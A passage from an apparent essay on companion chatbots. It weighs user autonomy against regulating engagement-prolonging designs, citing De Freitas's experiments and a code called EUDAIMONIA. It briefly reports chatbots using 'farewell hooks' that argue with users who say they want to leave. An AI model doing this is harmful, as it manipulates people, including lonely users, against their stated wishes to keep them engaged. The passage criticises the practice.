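Other objections concern autonomy. Television cliffhangers also keep adults up too late, but few people want a law against them. Someone who enjoys a chatbot asking about her day may resent a company deciding that the questions are bad for her. EUDAIMONIA's code allows for this to some extent, because its requirements are defaults that an informed adult can override.

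Respect for autonomy is also a reason to limit some of these designs. In De Freitas's experiments, many of the people who answered a farewell hook were repeating that they wanted to leave. A user who asks for a talkative companion probably wants it to ask questions during the evening, but her request is much weaker evidence that she wants it to argue when she says goodnight.

The objection is harder to answer for people who come only for company. A widower who opens a companion app after dinner has no task to complete, so a chatbot that kept looking for a closure point might seem to be trying to get rid of him. Shorter conversations wouldn't necessarily be better for him, especially if the alternative is an evening of silence. His closure point may just be a yawn, a mention of the time or a goodnight. Until then, the chatbot can talk for as long as he likes and ask questions he enjoys, provided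 it lets him go to bed when he wants to.
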